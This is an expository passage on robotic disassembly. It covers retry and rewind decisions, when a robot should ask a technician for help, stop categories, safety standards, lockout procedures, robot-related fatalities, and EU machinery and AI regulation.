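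The robot doesn't always need the exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on whether a case falls above or below the limit. That helps with the lid, since the robot should call whether the risk is 20% or 60%. It helps much less with the battery, where safe and unsafe risks differ by a fraction of a percentage point. If the monitor estimates 0.05% and the true risk is 0.5%, the robot continues with an expected loss of 20 euros to save 4 euros. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows more generally that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

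Asking an AI model how confident it is may not help either. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) tested six open vision-language models on diagnosing simulated robot failures from camera images. On failed grasps, one model always rated its confidence at 50 out of 100, and another always gave 100, even when it answered that nobody could determine the cause. These models were fairly small, and larger ones may do better, but a confidence rating would have to be extremely accurate to separate 0.05% from 0.5%.

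When damage is cheap, a factory can set a score threshold from experience. For the battery, it makes more sense to restrict the robot with a force limit, a blunt tool and a check before each irreversible step than to rely on an estimate of p.

### When another attempt is worth making

After an attempt that failed without damage, the robot can try again before calling. Let t be the cost of another attempt, s its chance of success and d its chance of causing damage that costs L. If the attempt neither succeeds nor causes damage, the robot calls. The expected cost is t + dL + (1 − s − d)c, which is less than the cost of calling at once when

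s > [t + d(L − c)]/c.

With t at 20 cents, d at 1% and L at 80 euros, another attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 24%. With L at 4,000 euros, the formula gives a threshold above 1,000%, so another attempt is never worthwhile.

The same calculation can set a limit on retries, because each failure makes it more likely that the problem is one retrying won't fix. Suppose 80% of failed unscrewing attempts come from poor alignment, which a retry fixes 80% of the time, and 20% come from a seized screw, which a retry never fixes. The first retry has a 64% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 36% chance, and if that fails, the third has only an 11% chance, so the robot should retry twice and then call.

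A retry limit has no such benefit if failures are independent. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) had a low-cost arm move a cube to a tray and back for 51 minutes. After a failed placement, the next placement succeeded 8 of 13 times (62%), compared with 60% overall. Calling after two consecutive failures doubled the number of calls per success and saved no robot time. However, the comparison covered only five sessions, and most of the extra human time came from cubes knocked out of reach, so the limit itself may have done little harm. In a pilot session, the arm twice stopped 1 to 2 cm above the cube, and its scheduler would have kept sending it back at 48 seconds per attempt.

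Whether a retry succeeds appears to depend on the kind of failure. *RoboARCade* (2026) tracked retries of failed subtasks by AI agents controlling robots. After a near miss, 9% to 37% of retries succeeded, depending on the agent and its setup. After a wrong approach, 2% to 26% succeeded and 38% to 76% repeated the wrong approach. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), a robot without access to help kept searching for an object because it did not detect that the object had been dropped.

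A retry should therefore change whatever caused the failure, and preferably nothing else. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote a robot's control code and added a second attempt at grasping a cube. The second attempt used the same sideways correction as the first, so it was likely to miss in the same way. When the agent varied the correction, grasping improved, but the same setting also shifted where the robot placed the cube by 1.5 cm. Success reached 83% after the agent gave grasping and placing separate settings. Similarly, a disassembly robot that tilts its driver for a second attempt could disrupt a later step if it doesn't undo the tilt.

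### Returning to an earlier state

A learned policy may need to return to a familiar situation before it can try again. *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) moves the arm back to an earlier point in the task, as ARMADA does, but then restarts the policy without a person's help.

The alarm comes from a score called TIDE, the average squared difference between the policy's new action chunk and its previous plan for the same moments. STAC also compares successive plans, but TIDE needs only one new chunk per step and takes very little computing time. Engineers set its threshold from ten successful runs.

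Before deployment, a vision-language model marks moments in the demonstrations that are suitable for a restart, such as just after the gripper has closed on an object. The policy's image encoder turns each of these checkpoints into an embedding. During a run, the system compares the current embedding with the stored ones to find the checkpoint the robot passed most recently. After an alarm, the arm goes back to its recorded position at that checkpoint, the system deletes the old plan, and the policy starts again.

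Zheng and colleagues tested this on six tasks with a physical two-armed robot, with 20 runs per task in each condition. Without disturbances, the average success rate rose from 66.7% to 80.0%. When an operator interfered until a subtask failed, it rose from 18.3% to 76.7%. The undisturbed figures are the better guide to normal production, because the operator deliberately caused failures that the ordinary policy had no way to recover from.

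The choice of checkpoint affected success more than the choice of alarm. Success under disturbance was 67.5% with the alarm from FAIL-Detect. It was 20.8% with TIDE's alarm and a rewind that stopped as soon as the score returned to normal, because the arm was still on the path that had led to the failure.

Rewinding suits unit D, where the bit has slipped and the screw head is still sound. As with ARMADA, it cannot undo damage. Zheng and colleagues assume that nothing blocks the way back, and they leave checking the scene before the restart to future work. They set no limit on rewinds. Successful runs used 1.26 rewinds on average, so a limit of two or three might prevent few successes on tasks like theirs. On a glued lid, an unlimited policy could keep rewinding and pulling until the plastic cracked.

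### Switching to another method

A robot with several tools can also change its plan. Baumgärtner, Hansjosten and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology built a planner for this in *From CAD to POMDP* (2025), which appeared at the ICRA robotics conference in 2026. The planner treats disassembly as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the product's condition, such as whether a screw has rusted in place or old adhesive holds two parts together.

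The planner starts from the product's design files, which show the directions in which each part can move past its neighbours. In place of a yes or no, it uses a probability ψ_ij that part i can move relative to part j in a given direction. The chance of removing part i is

p_success × max over directions of (ψ_i1 × ψ_i2 × … × ψ_in),

where p_success is the chance that the tool works on a part that is free to move. If a lid has a 90% chance of being free of the housing and an 80% chance of being free of a bracket, and the gripper always works, the chance of removing the lid is 72%.

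The planner takes its starting beliefs from an initial inspection or experience with earlier units. After each attempt, a depth camera checks whether the part has moved, and the planner updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule. Suppose a screw has a 30% chance of being stuck, and the camera reports no movement for 90% of stuck screws and 5% of free ones. After a report of no movement, the chance that the screw is stuck is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.035), or 89%. Baumgärtner and colleagues assumed a camera that makes no errors, so a single report moved this probability to 0% or 100%.

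The planner then searches for the sequence with the lowest expected time, including tool changes, plus a penalty for the value of any part it destroys. The penalty makes the planner less likely to choose cutting straight through to the target part. Suppose unscrewing takes 40 seconds and milling the lid off counts as 120 seconds, including the penalty. Trying to unscrew first has an expected total of 40 + 120q seconds, where q is the chance that the screw is stuck, so it is the better choice when q is below two thirds.

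The team repeated each operation 30 times, with random errors in the estimated position, to measure its reliability. The gripper removed its parts in all 30 attempts. The screwdriver succeeded in 60% of attempts when it went straight to the estimated position, and in all 30 when it searched for the screw head in a spiral. These figures measure tolerance of position errors and don't cover rusted screws. The team entered the success rate as 100%, but a method that fails 9% of the time still has about a 6% chance of succeeding 30 times in a row.

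In simulation, the planner matched a conventional one on new products and was faster and more consistent as stuck screws became more likely. On one electric motor, it eventually skipped the screws and milled the lid off straight away. It had no advantage on an angle grinder, because that robot had no milling tool and so had no alternative to unscrewing.

The team also ran one test of each kind on the physical robots. An experimenter imitated a stuck screw by screwing one back into the motor. The robot detected that the screw was still there, switched to milling, and took out the rotor. On the grinder, it detected that a screw was missing and skipped the step of removing it. These staged tests show that the whole chain can work, but not how often it does. The planner assumes that milling always succeeds, and eWeek's *KIT Robot Adapts Mid-Task to Disassemble Broken Machines* (2026) notes that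 the research gives no figures for cost per device or large-scale throughput.

The planner's list of actions does not include a call to a technician. Engineers could add one, with a penalty in seconds, and the planner would choose it when every other option was slower or more destructive, as with the grinder that has a stuck screw.

### Asking when several actions remain plausible

Sometimes the robot can carry out several actions but does not know which one the user wants. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this called KnowNo. A language model lists possible next steps, adds an option for anything not on the list, and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. Conformal prediction sets a cut-off from example scenarios. If only one option passes, the robot carries it out, and if several pass, it asks a person to choose. With a cut-off of 0.25,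 the robot would ask if two options had confidences of 0.55 and 0.30, but not if they had 0.80 and 0.10.

The robot sorted toy food successfully in 74% of 50 trials, close to the target of 75%. Without help, it succeeded in 38%. It asked for help in 92% of trials, which would be far too often for a factory, but the researchers had deliberately withheld some of the user's preferences.

KnowNo assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out whichever action they choose. On unit C, lifting the lid would probably be the only plausible next step, so the robot would go ahead without asking. The method also aims for a given success rate without taking the cost of a call into account.

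Later systems address some of these gaps. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes Ask Before You Act, a 2025 system that uses the uncertainty in a vision-language-action policy's own output to decide when to ask. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can do whatever the plan requires. Its system, UPS, draws ten candidate movement sequences from the policy, and a learned model of the world predicts where each would lead. A vision-language model compares the predicted outcomes with the instruction. If one outcome fits, the robot proceeds, and if several fit, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control.

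When a physical robot sorted a cup, people controlled the arm for 6% of the steps under UPS, 10% when a person decided when to step in, and 16% when disagreement among several policies triggered a request for help. UPS counted each question as one step, which favours a method that asks questions. UPS would probably still miss unit C, because a world model trained on loose lids would predict that the lid comes off.

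Pathak and Krishna added a penalty for asking and the option of consulting another sensor. After a failure, their simulated robot must choose a repair. The right repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question carries a penalty of 3. The person answers correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% and wrongly 5%. If a is the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected penalty is 11 − 10a for acting and 6 − 1.5a for asking, so the robot should ask when a is below about 59%. If the penalty for a question is 6, the threshold falls to 24%, and if it is 10, the robot should never ask.

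None of the six models adjusted properly to the price of asking a question, and one asked every time, whether the price was 1 or 10. Force readings were often a better source of information than a person. A simple classifier identified the cause of failed grasps 99% of the time from force data, while no image-based method exceeded 55%. Unit C should therefore read the wrist sensor before calling the technician, who may still have to free the lid.

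### How much to leave to the robot

The case for more autonomy is that many failures need only another attempt or a different tool. Rewind-IL eliminated about 40% of failures in undisturbed runs, and each of those failures might otherwise have required a call. The Karlsruhe planner could prevent many more calls on products whose screws often rust.

The argument against letting the robot attempt recovery is that this often means pulling harder, cutting or heating, the actions most likely to break a stuck part. The glued phone batteries described earlier are one example. Electric-car packs carry a risk of electric shock and of thermal runaway, a self-heating battery fire that is hard to extinguish. Allen and colleagues discharged their pack to 0 volts before working on it, and they recommend automating the repetitive operations while people keep flexible oversight. The success rates for Rewind-IL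 and the Karlsruhe planner don't show whether recovery attempts are worth the risk, because neither study reports how much damage they caused.

Some evidence suggests that access to help is worthwhile when mistakes are expensive. In the electrical tasks of *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), the option to ask for help cut the average cost per run, including penalties for failure and charges for help, by 13.5% to 27.5%. The size of that saving depends on the penalties the benchmark's designers chose.

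Engineers can test a planned recovery in advance much more easily than an improvised one. The Karlsruhe robot mills along a path computed from the design files, so a factory could try that path on scrap units and measure the heat and the clearance from the battery. When a policy pulls harder because its last pull failed, there is no such path to test beforehand. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends limits on force, travel, retries and time for each task, and says the robot should stop or ask for assistance when it reaches any of them.

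For the battery job, reasonable starting limits might be two retries per screw at low torque and one test pull on the lid at 15 newtons. Prying, cutting or heating near the battery should require a technician until the factory has tested a procedure for that product.

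## Stopping the arm and letting a technician in safely

Once the robot has called for help, the arm has to stop, and a technician may have to reach into the space where it was moving. The best stop for the unit is not always the best one for the technician. If the arm stays powered, it can keep supporting a half-lifted lid, but it can also start moving again. Cutting the power prevents this, but the arm may then drop whatever it was holding.

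### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. They differ in when the machine cuts power to its motors.

A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. The motors can no longer slow the arm, so the joints keep turning by inertia until friction brakes stop them, as Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* explains. Because each joint brakes as fast as it can, the tool may leave its programmed path. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, this stop is used when the robot exceeds a safety limit or when the safety-related parts of its control system have a fault. The stop also wears the joint brakes, and Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* advises against it unless it is unavoidable.

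In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm along its path, and the controller cuts the power once the arm is still. A category 2 stop is the same except that the power stays on, so a safety function has to check that the joints don't move. Category 2 is the gentlest on the work, but according to wenglor's *Stop Category*, machines may not use it to shut down when there is danger. An emergency stop therefore has to be category 0 or 1.

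On the battery job, the three categories would have these effects:

| Stop | Arm holding a battery | Turning screwdriver | Blade cutting through glue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | The arm may swerve or sag before the brakes grip, and a gripper that needs power may let go | The bit coasts, and the arm may drag it sideways in the screw | The blade may swerve towards the battery, then stays wedged under load |
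| Category 1 | The arm stops on its path, but the gripper may still let go when the power goes off | The bit can stop before the power goes off | The blade stops on its path, then stays wedged under load |
| Category 2 | The arm and gripper keep their hold | The bit stops, but its motor could start again | The motors may keep pushing the blade |

The screwdriver has its own motor, so stopping the arm stops the tool only if the engineers have linked the two. Cutting the tool's power may not stop it quickly. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes a drive that coasts to a standstill after a category 0 stop, and says the function that removes its torque is meant to prevent an unintended start. Friction stops a bit seated in a screw almost immediately, but a milling cutter like the one on the Karlsruhe robot can spin for longer, so the gate should stay locked until the cutter is at rest.

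According to Schneider Electric's summary of the emergency-stop standard, a machine may need more than one of these stops, depending on its risk assessment and function. When the monitor raises an alarm in a closed, empty cell, category 2 is usually the sensible choice, because the arm can then put the part down or release its pull. When someone opens the gate, either the power must go off or a safety function must guarantee that the arm stays still.

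### When standing still is not safe

A stationary arm can still drop its load. A vacuum gripper lets go if the pump stops and nothing seals the line, whereas a gripper closed by a spring holds on without power. Dropping the small battery in the example might damage only the unit. A 10 kg module from a car battery, dropped from half a metre above the bench, would land with about 49 joules of energy, as much as a 1 kg hammer falling five metres.

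Spring force is harder to see, and an arm under stiffness control pulls like a spring. In the earlier example, the arm pulled on the glued lid with a controlled stiffness of 5 N per millimetre. If it makes a category 2 stop at 15 N and the controller keeps the same target, it keeps pulling at 15 N. When the technician cuts the last of the glue, the lid jumps 2.6 mm. At 30 N it jumps 5.6 mm, enough to knock a blade into someone's hand.

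The robot should therefore lower its target until the wrist sensor reads almost no force, then open the gripper and back away, all while it still has power. Cutting the power removes the controller's pull, but a bent lid or a half-released clip can still spring back. The brakes can also leave a hand trapped between the arm and the housing. Many arms let a person release a brake manually, but the arm may then fall under its own weight.

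Stopping the arm does little to make a damaged battery safe, because its cells may keep heating and thermal runaway can begin some time after the damage. A category 0 stop could leave the gripper clamped around the battery with no way to move it. If nobody is in the robot cell, it may be safer to drop the battery into a fireproof container before stopping. The engineers have to plan and test that movement in advance and make it impossible while the gate is open. The smoke extraction and the temperature sensor need a power supply that stays on when the robot is stopped.

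### How far the tool travels first

All of this begins only after the alarm. Suppose a monitor checks the run five times a second and raises an alarm after three rejected checks in a row, to avoid stopping for a single odd reading. The checks are 0.2 seconds apart. If the problem starts just after a check, the first rejection comes 0.2 seconds later and the third after 0.6 seconds. A tool moving at 0.25 m/s covers

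0.25 m/s × 0.6 s = 0.15 m,

or 150 mm, before braking begins. If the problem starts just before a check, the delay is 0.4 seconds and the distance is 100 mm.

Braking adds much less at this speed. With a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², the tool stops in another 12.5 mm.

| Tool speed | Distance in 0.6 s | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 m/s | 12 mm | Under 0.1 mm |
| 0.25 m/s | 150 mm | 12.5 mm |
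| 1 m/s | 600 mm | 200 mm |

The middle speed is already slow for a factory. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, sets it as the maximum when a person moves the arm in manual mode. The first row is the speed of the lift in the glued-lid example, where the plastic cracked after 8 mm of commanded movement. A three-check rule would let the arm move 12 mm, so even this slow lift would crack the lid.

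The arm keeps moving while the detector computes its score. At 0.25 m/s, it travels another 10 mm in the 0.04 seconds that logpZO needs. STAC would be too slow to run five times a second.

Delay matters even more when the aim is to protect a person. Another standard, ISO 13855, gives the distance between a light curtain (a row of beams that detects someone crossing it) and the danger behind it:

S = K × T + C.

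K is the person's speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 m/s for walking. T is the time from detection until the machine is still, and C allows for how far a hand can reach before the curtain detects it. With T at 0.3 seconds, the first term is 0.48 m. An extra 0.6 seconds would raise it to 1.44 m and make the cell much larger. The formula also requires an upper limit on T, which a learned monitor lacks because it may never raise the alarm.

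### Keeping the monitor apart from the safety functions

In the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, Part 1, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished application and its cell. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 version. IDEC, which makes safety switches, says the additions include a binding annex on how well these functions must perform.

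Under the earlier edition, nearly every safety function had to reach performance level d, a measure of reliability, with category 3. Category 3 requires a circuit designed so that a single fault does not disable the function, and is unrelated to the stop categories. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, reports that the new edition has largely dropped this rule. Part 2 instead lists the safety functions of a robot application in an informative annex, with a level for each. Mitsubishi Electric explains that the functions in the annex are required, such as the emergency stop, optional, such as slowing down where an operator may come close, or conditional.

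The old level remains one of three minimum options. According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, the other two both require safety integrity level 2, a comparable grade from another standard. One also requires hardware that tolerates one fault, and the other also requires fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. That limit equals about one dangerous failure in 258 years of continuous running.

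A learned monitor cannot easily meet such a requirement. Engineers calculate a safety relay's failure rate from the known failure rates of its components, but no comparable data exist for a neural network's judgements. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the monitor's rate of dangerous errors was low enough, engineers would have to run it for about 6.8 million hours without one, or more than 770 years on a single robot.

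If 2% of 250 units fail in an eight-hour shift and the monitor misses 22% of failures, as FLOAT did in the mug-hanging tests, it would miss about one failure per shift. That is 0.14 per hour, roughly 300,000 times the permitted rate. The two rates count different events, since most missed failures endanger only the unit, but better training alone is unlikely to close a gap that large.

Duplicating the monitor would not help either, because two copies of the same network give the same wrong answer to the same image. A second relay makes a circuit safer because two relays seldom fail at the same moment by chance. Retraining causes a further difficulty because it changes the function that an assessor approved. An online threshold of the kind described earlier would change it after every unit.

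For these reasons, engineers normally build two layers. The monitor can request a stop, but it can't prevent, delay or cancel one. A separate safety controller reads the gate switches, the emergency stop, the joint speeds and any person-detecting scanner, and acts on them regardless of the monitor's score. Universal Robots' safety functions, for example, are certified to performance level d, category 3. Its robots can switch between normal and reduced limits through a safety input. A scanner at the edge of the cell could control that input, but an all-clear from the monitor should not.

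A drawback of this separation is that certified sensors detect open gates and excessive speed but not a battery that has begun to swell, which a camera with learned software might notice. The factory can use the camera's warning as an extra reason to stop, but it should size the guards and choose the stops as if the warning did not exist.

### How a call can create danger

While the robot works alone in its cell, the guards protect everyone outside. A call brings someone to the robot when it is behaving oddly. With FLOAT's marble-pouring figures, the line above would have about 5 true alarms and 21 false ones per shift. If a technician entered the cell for every alarm, there would be about 6,600 entries in a year of 250 shifts, about 5,400 of them for units that needed no help.

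A false alarm can therefore put a technician at risk by sending them into the robot's work area unnecessarily. The cost of a call, set at 4 euros in the earlier examples, should include this risk. Remote control, which the next section covers, can avoid some of these entries.

The danger has long been documented, although the known cases involve conventional robots. On 18 June 2016, an assembly line stopped at Ajin USA, a car-parts plant in Cusseta, Alabama. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, entered a robot cell with three colleagues to deal with a faulty sensor signal. The robot suddenly restarted and crushed her, according to the Department of Labor (2016). The department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cited the company for 23 violations, 19 of them wilful, the most serious class, and also cited two staffing agencies.

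The company later pleaded guilty to wilfully violating the standard on lockout, the procedure that keeps a machine's energy off while someone works on it. The Justice Department reported a $500,000 fine (the legal maximum), $1 million in restitution to Elsea's estate and three years of probation. Its terms included a full review of the lockout procedures, weekly inspections and a way for employees to report safety concerns anonymously. OSHA's *Auto Parts Manufacturer Agrees to Implement Aggressive Safety and Health Policies* (2020) describes Elsea as a temporary worker. The company contested the citations, and OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations* (2023) announced $1.3 million in penalties almost seven years after the death.

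A robot that has stopped because of a sensor fault may start moving again as soon as it receives the right signal. Repairing the fault can supply that signal and so restart the robot.

A learning robot could repeat this in a less obvious way. On unit C, the score rises because the lid is stuck. When the technician frees it, the image looks familiar again and the score falls below the threshold. If the program resumes whenever the score returns to normal, the arm starts while the technician's hands are still on the lid. Automatic recovery carries a similar risk. Rewind-IL moves the arm back to a checkpoint after an alarm, and anyone who mistook the pause for a full stop could be in the way. Once the robot has called a technician, the program should block both resuming and rewinding, and a safety function should enforce the block.

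In November 2023, a robotics company worker in his forties died at a pepper-sorting plant in South Gyeongsang province, South Korea. The plant had a robot that lifted boxes onto pallets, and sensor problems had already delayed its test run by two days. He was checking the sensor while the arm could still move, and the arm grabbed him and pressed him against the conveyor, according to police accounts carried by the Yonhap news agency.

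These circumstances appear to be common among fatal robot accidents in the US. *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), a study from the government's workplace-safety institute, NIOSH, found 41 deaths in the national register of fatal injuries. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck or caught the person. The descriptions of 24 deaths mention maintenance, and 17 of those give the task. In 12 of the 17, the person was unjamming the machine, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting, which are also the jobs a robot would typically call a technician to do.

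Layne considers 41 a likely undercount, because the search relied on words such as "robot" appearing in short descriptions. The share of deaths linked to maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second, but the later descriptions were also more detailed. The register doesn't record how often people entered robot cells, so nobody can calculate the risk per entry from it. With 41 deaths nationwide in 26 years, that risk is presumably very small, but a factory's total risk grows with the number of entries. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024), an overview page updated in October 2026, still cites this study for deaths.

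Nonfatal injuries are more common. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims. About 85% were for medical care only or at most a week off work, while six cases of permanent total disability made up nearly half of the total cost. The robot was powered in 522 cases and unpowered in 202, and the records were unclear for the other 352. Cutting the power does not remove every hazard, since people also strain their backs on robot parts and trip over them.

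Yearly claims in Ohio fell by about half over the two decades, which Suresh and colleagues attribute partly to better safety standards. They also found 98 claims by temporary-agency workers in manufacturing, and say that unfamiliar workplaces and insufficient training put such workers at particular risk. A factory that sends whoever is free to answer the robot's call would run the same risks.

### Lockout and restart

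Lockout protects a person by physically preventing anyone from restoring the energy. Under OSHA's standard, the worker shuts the machine down, disconnects each energy source, and fits a personal lock and tag to each disconnecting device. The worker then releases or restrains any stored energy, such as compressed air or a raised arm, and tries to start the machine to confirm that it is de-energized. When four people enter, as at Ajin, each needs their own lock, so nobody can restore the power until all four are out.

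The standard exempts minor tool changes, adjustments and other minor servicing during normal production if the work is routine, repetitive and integral to production, and if other measures protect the worker effectively. Replacing a worn bit at a station that the arm can't reach might qualify. The case for freeing a glued lid inside the cell is much weaker, since the standard's definition of servicing includes unjamming and a robot calls a technician because the unit is unusual. Even if such calls came 26 times a shift and a manager described them as routine, the exception would still require effective protection.

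The time a full lockout takes adds to the temptation to skip it. If each lockout took five minutes, 26 of them would take 130 minutes, more than a quarter of an eight-hour shift, and many of those visits would last under a minute. Reducing false alarms therefore improves safety as well as saving time. Where the exception applies, an interlocked gate with a removable key is much quicker. The technician can remove the key only when the machine is in a safe state, and carrying it inside prevents anyone else from starting the robot.

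Some jobs, such as many sensor checks, need power. OSHA's standard allows workers to restore it temporarily for a test after they have cleared away tools and moved people out of danger, but they must lock the machine out again before work continues. If someone has to stay close while the arm moves, the usual protection is manual mode, in which the arm moves at no more than 0.25 m/s and only while the person holds a switch halfway down. Letting go of the switch stops the arm, and so does squeezing it harder, which people often do when startled.

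Closing the gate should not restart the arm. The technician should first reset the safety system with a button outside the cell, placed where nobody inside can reach it and where the technician can see the whole cell, and then give a separate start command. If a conveyor or tall fixture blocks the view, the cell needs a scanner that covers the hidden area, or a second button in that area that the technician has to press on the way out.

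A restart from another room is harder to make safe, because the robot's cameras point at the unit and may not show someone crouching beside it. According to IDEC's list, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 has a new clause on local control, remote control and a single point of control. With a single point of control, only one station at a time can make the robot move. A remote operator then can't start the arm while a colleague has control at the bench, but this protects the colleague only if they take control before reaching in.

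On unit C, the sequence might run as follows. The force limit stops the pull at 15 N, and the arm makes a category 2 stop. It releases the tension, opens the gripper and moves to a parking position while the gate is still locked. The technician requests entry, the safety controller cuts the power, and the gate unlocks once the arm and the screwdriver have stopped moving. The technician locks out the robot, frees the lid and leaves, then removes the lock, closes the gate, resets the system and starts the robot from outside.

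### The rules in force and the 2026 delay

OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, so in the United States the main rules that apply are the lockout standard and the general rules on machine guarding. In the European Union, machinery placed on the market before 20 January 2027 must comply with the 2006 Machinery Directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025). On that date the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Directive, according to a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly. IBF Solutions reports that some in industry had called for a postponement, which the European trade unions opposed. In autumn 2026, the announcement of RISE's *Webinar* for manufacturers still listed the same date.

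Both laws require manufacturers to provide a way to isolate the machine from its energy sources and discharge any energy that remains stored. Circuits that hold a part in place may stay live if the manufacturer takes special steps to protect the operator. If a stop leaves the motors under power, the machine must monitor and maintain the standstill.

The Regulation adds rules for machine learning, which require an outside body to assess safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and perform safety functions. Machines with such behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space and record data on their safety-related decisions. It is less clear whether a network whose weights never change after delivery counts as self-evolving.

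The EU's AI Act was due to add further duties for high-risk AI in regulated products from August 2027. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge of a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, resist relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it safely.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed when and how the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to machinery. It moved machinery to a part of the Act where those duties do not apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The added requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

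| From | What applies | Which systems it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC | New machinery, with or without AI |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | New machinery, with extra rules for self-evolving behaviour |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses | Listed uses of AI, including some software that manages workers |
| 2 August 2028 | AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | High-risk AI that is a safety component of machinery or is itself machinery |

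The third row could be indirectly relevant to a robot cell. Software that assigns calls to technicians based on their individual behaviour, or that rates their performance, would probably fall under the Act's list of high-risk uses in employment. Article 14 would then apply directly to that software, eight months before the corresponding rules apply to the arm.

Whether a monitor is covered depends largely on its purpose. The new definition of a safety component covers components whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, and components whose failure endangers them. The law's introduction excludes systems that serve only performance, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety. The definition would normally exclude a monitor that detects stripped screws, but it would probably include one that a manufacturer sells to prevent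 pierced batteries. Describing the battery monitor as quality control would not necessarily exclude it if its failure could start a fire.

Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that the change leaves workers facing uncertainty until August 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI-supported brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. They also warn that narrowing the definition further could remove systems like this brake from the high-risk class.

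"Limbo" is a little strong, because the Machinery Regulation's own rules on self-evolving safety systems, including the duty to record data, take effect in January 2027. The criticism is more convincing about the transition. Until the machinery rules have their own AI standards, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act, and a machine that meets them is legally presumed to conform. By October 2026, only one such standard had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online timeline updated by its research service. The rest were still in development. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, also notes that the reform's effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

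Article 26 of the AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but this duty may not carry over to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission is not required to include it, and the Regulation is addressed mainly to those who make and sell machines. The maker of the battery cell may therefore have to design it so that a technician can oversee and stop it, while the factory's duty to send someone trained for the job will rest on general workplace-safety law.

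## Passing control to the technician and back

A technician can settle many calls without entering the cell. They can confirm at a glance on a screen that a label is harmless, or steer the arm from outside with remote controls. Entry and lockout are necessary only when the work must be done by hand.

### From the alert to the handback

A handover has seven steps: alert, acknowledgement, case review, choice of help, action, check and handback. On unit C, the alert gives the cell, the problem (a lid that has not moved) and the urgency. A stuck lid can wait ten minutes, but a battery that is heating up needs attention sooner. A technician acknowledges the call so that nobody else answers it, and the arm stays stopped in the meantime. The technician looks at the images and force readings, decides whether to work remotely or by hand, and frees the lid. Before handing back control, the technician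 checks that the lid is loose and no tools remain in the cell.

*On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* tested a similar sequence with two household robots that collected rubbish. After a failure, a language model could write a request describing the problem, and planning paused. The operator steered the robot, then described in plain words what they had done, and the language model used that description to plan the next action. Twelve participants had 25 minutes to collect six items. They averaged 2.7 items when they steered the robots throughout and 1.6 when they helped on request. The robots collected none on their own. All participants did the three versions in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison.

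The end of a handover can also go wrong. In one run, the operator had already put the item in the box and was returning the arm to its starting posture when the two robots collided. Returning the arm to a safe posture therefore needs as much planning as the repair.

### What the robot passes on

The technician arrives in the middle of a job and needs to know how it got there. For unit C, the robot could send this record:

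| Item | Content for unit C |
|---|---|
| Step reached | All eight screws out, first lift of the lid |
| Expected | The lid comes free at about 10 N, then hangs at about 2 N |
| Observed | 15 N after 3 mm of commanded lift, with no movement |
| Forces | The full force curve, and any twist towards one corner |
| Held now | Nothing; the gripper is open and the arm is parked |
| Already tried | One test pull, no retries |
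| Possible causes | Glue, a hidden screw or an unreleased clip |

The last row lists guesses, and the record should label them as guesses. If a guess were recorded as "glue detected", a technician might run a blade along the seam and hit a hidden screw. The list of earlier attempts also prevents damage, because a technician who doesn't know about the test pull may repeat it with more force.

The technician also has to pass information back to the robot. If the technician takes the lid off completely, the next step is to remove the battery. A policy that tries to lift the lid again could close its gripper on the battery. The technician should therefore record what has changed, including any glue left on the rim.

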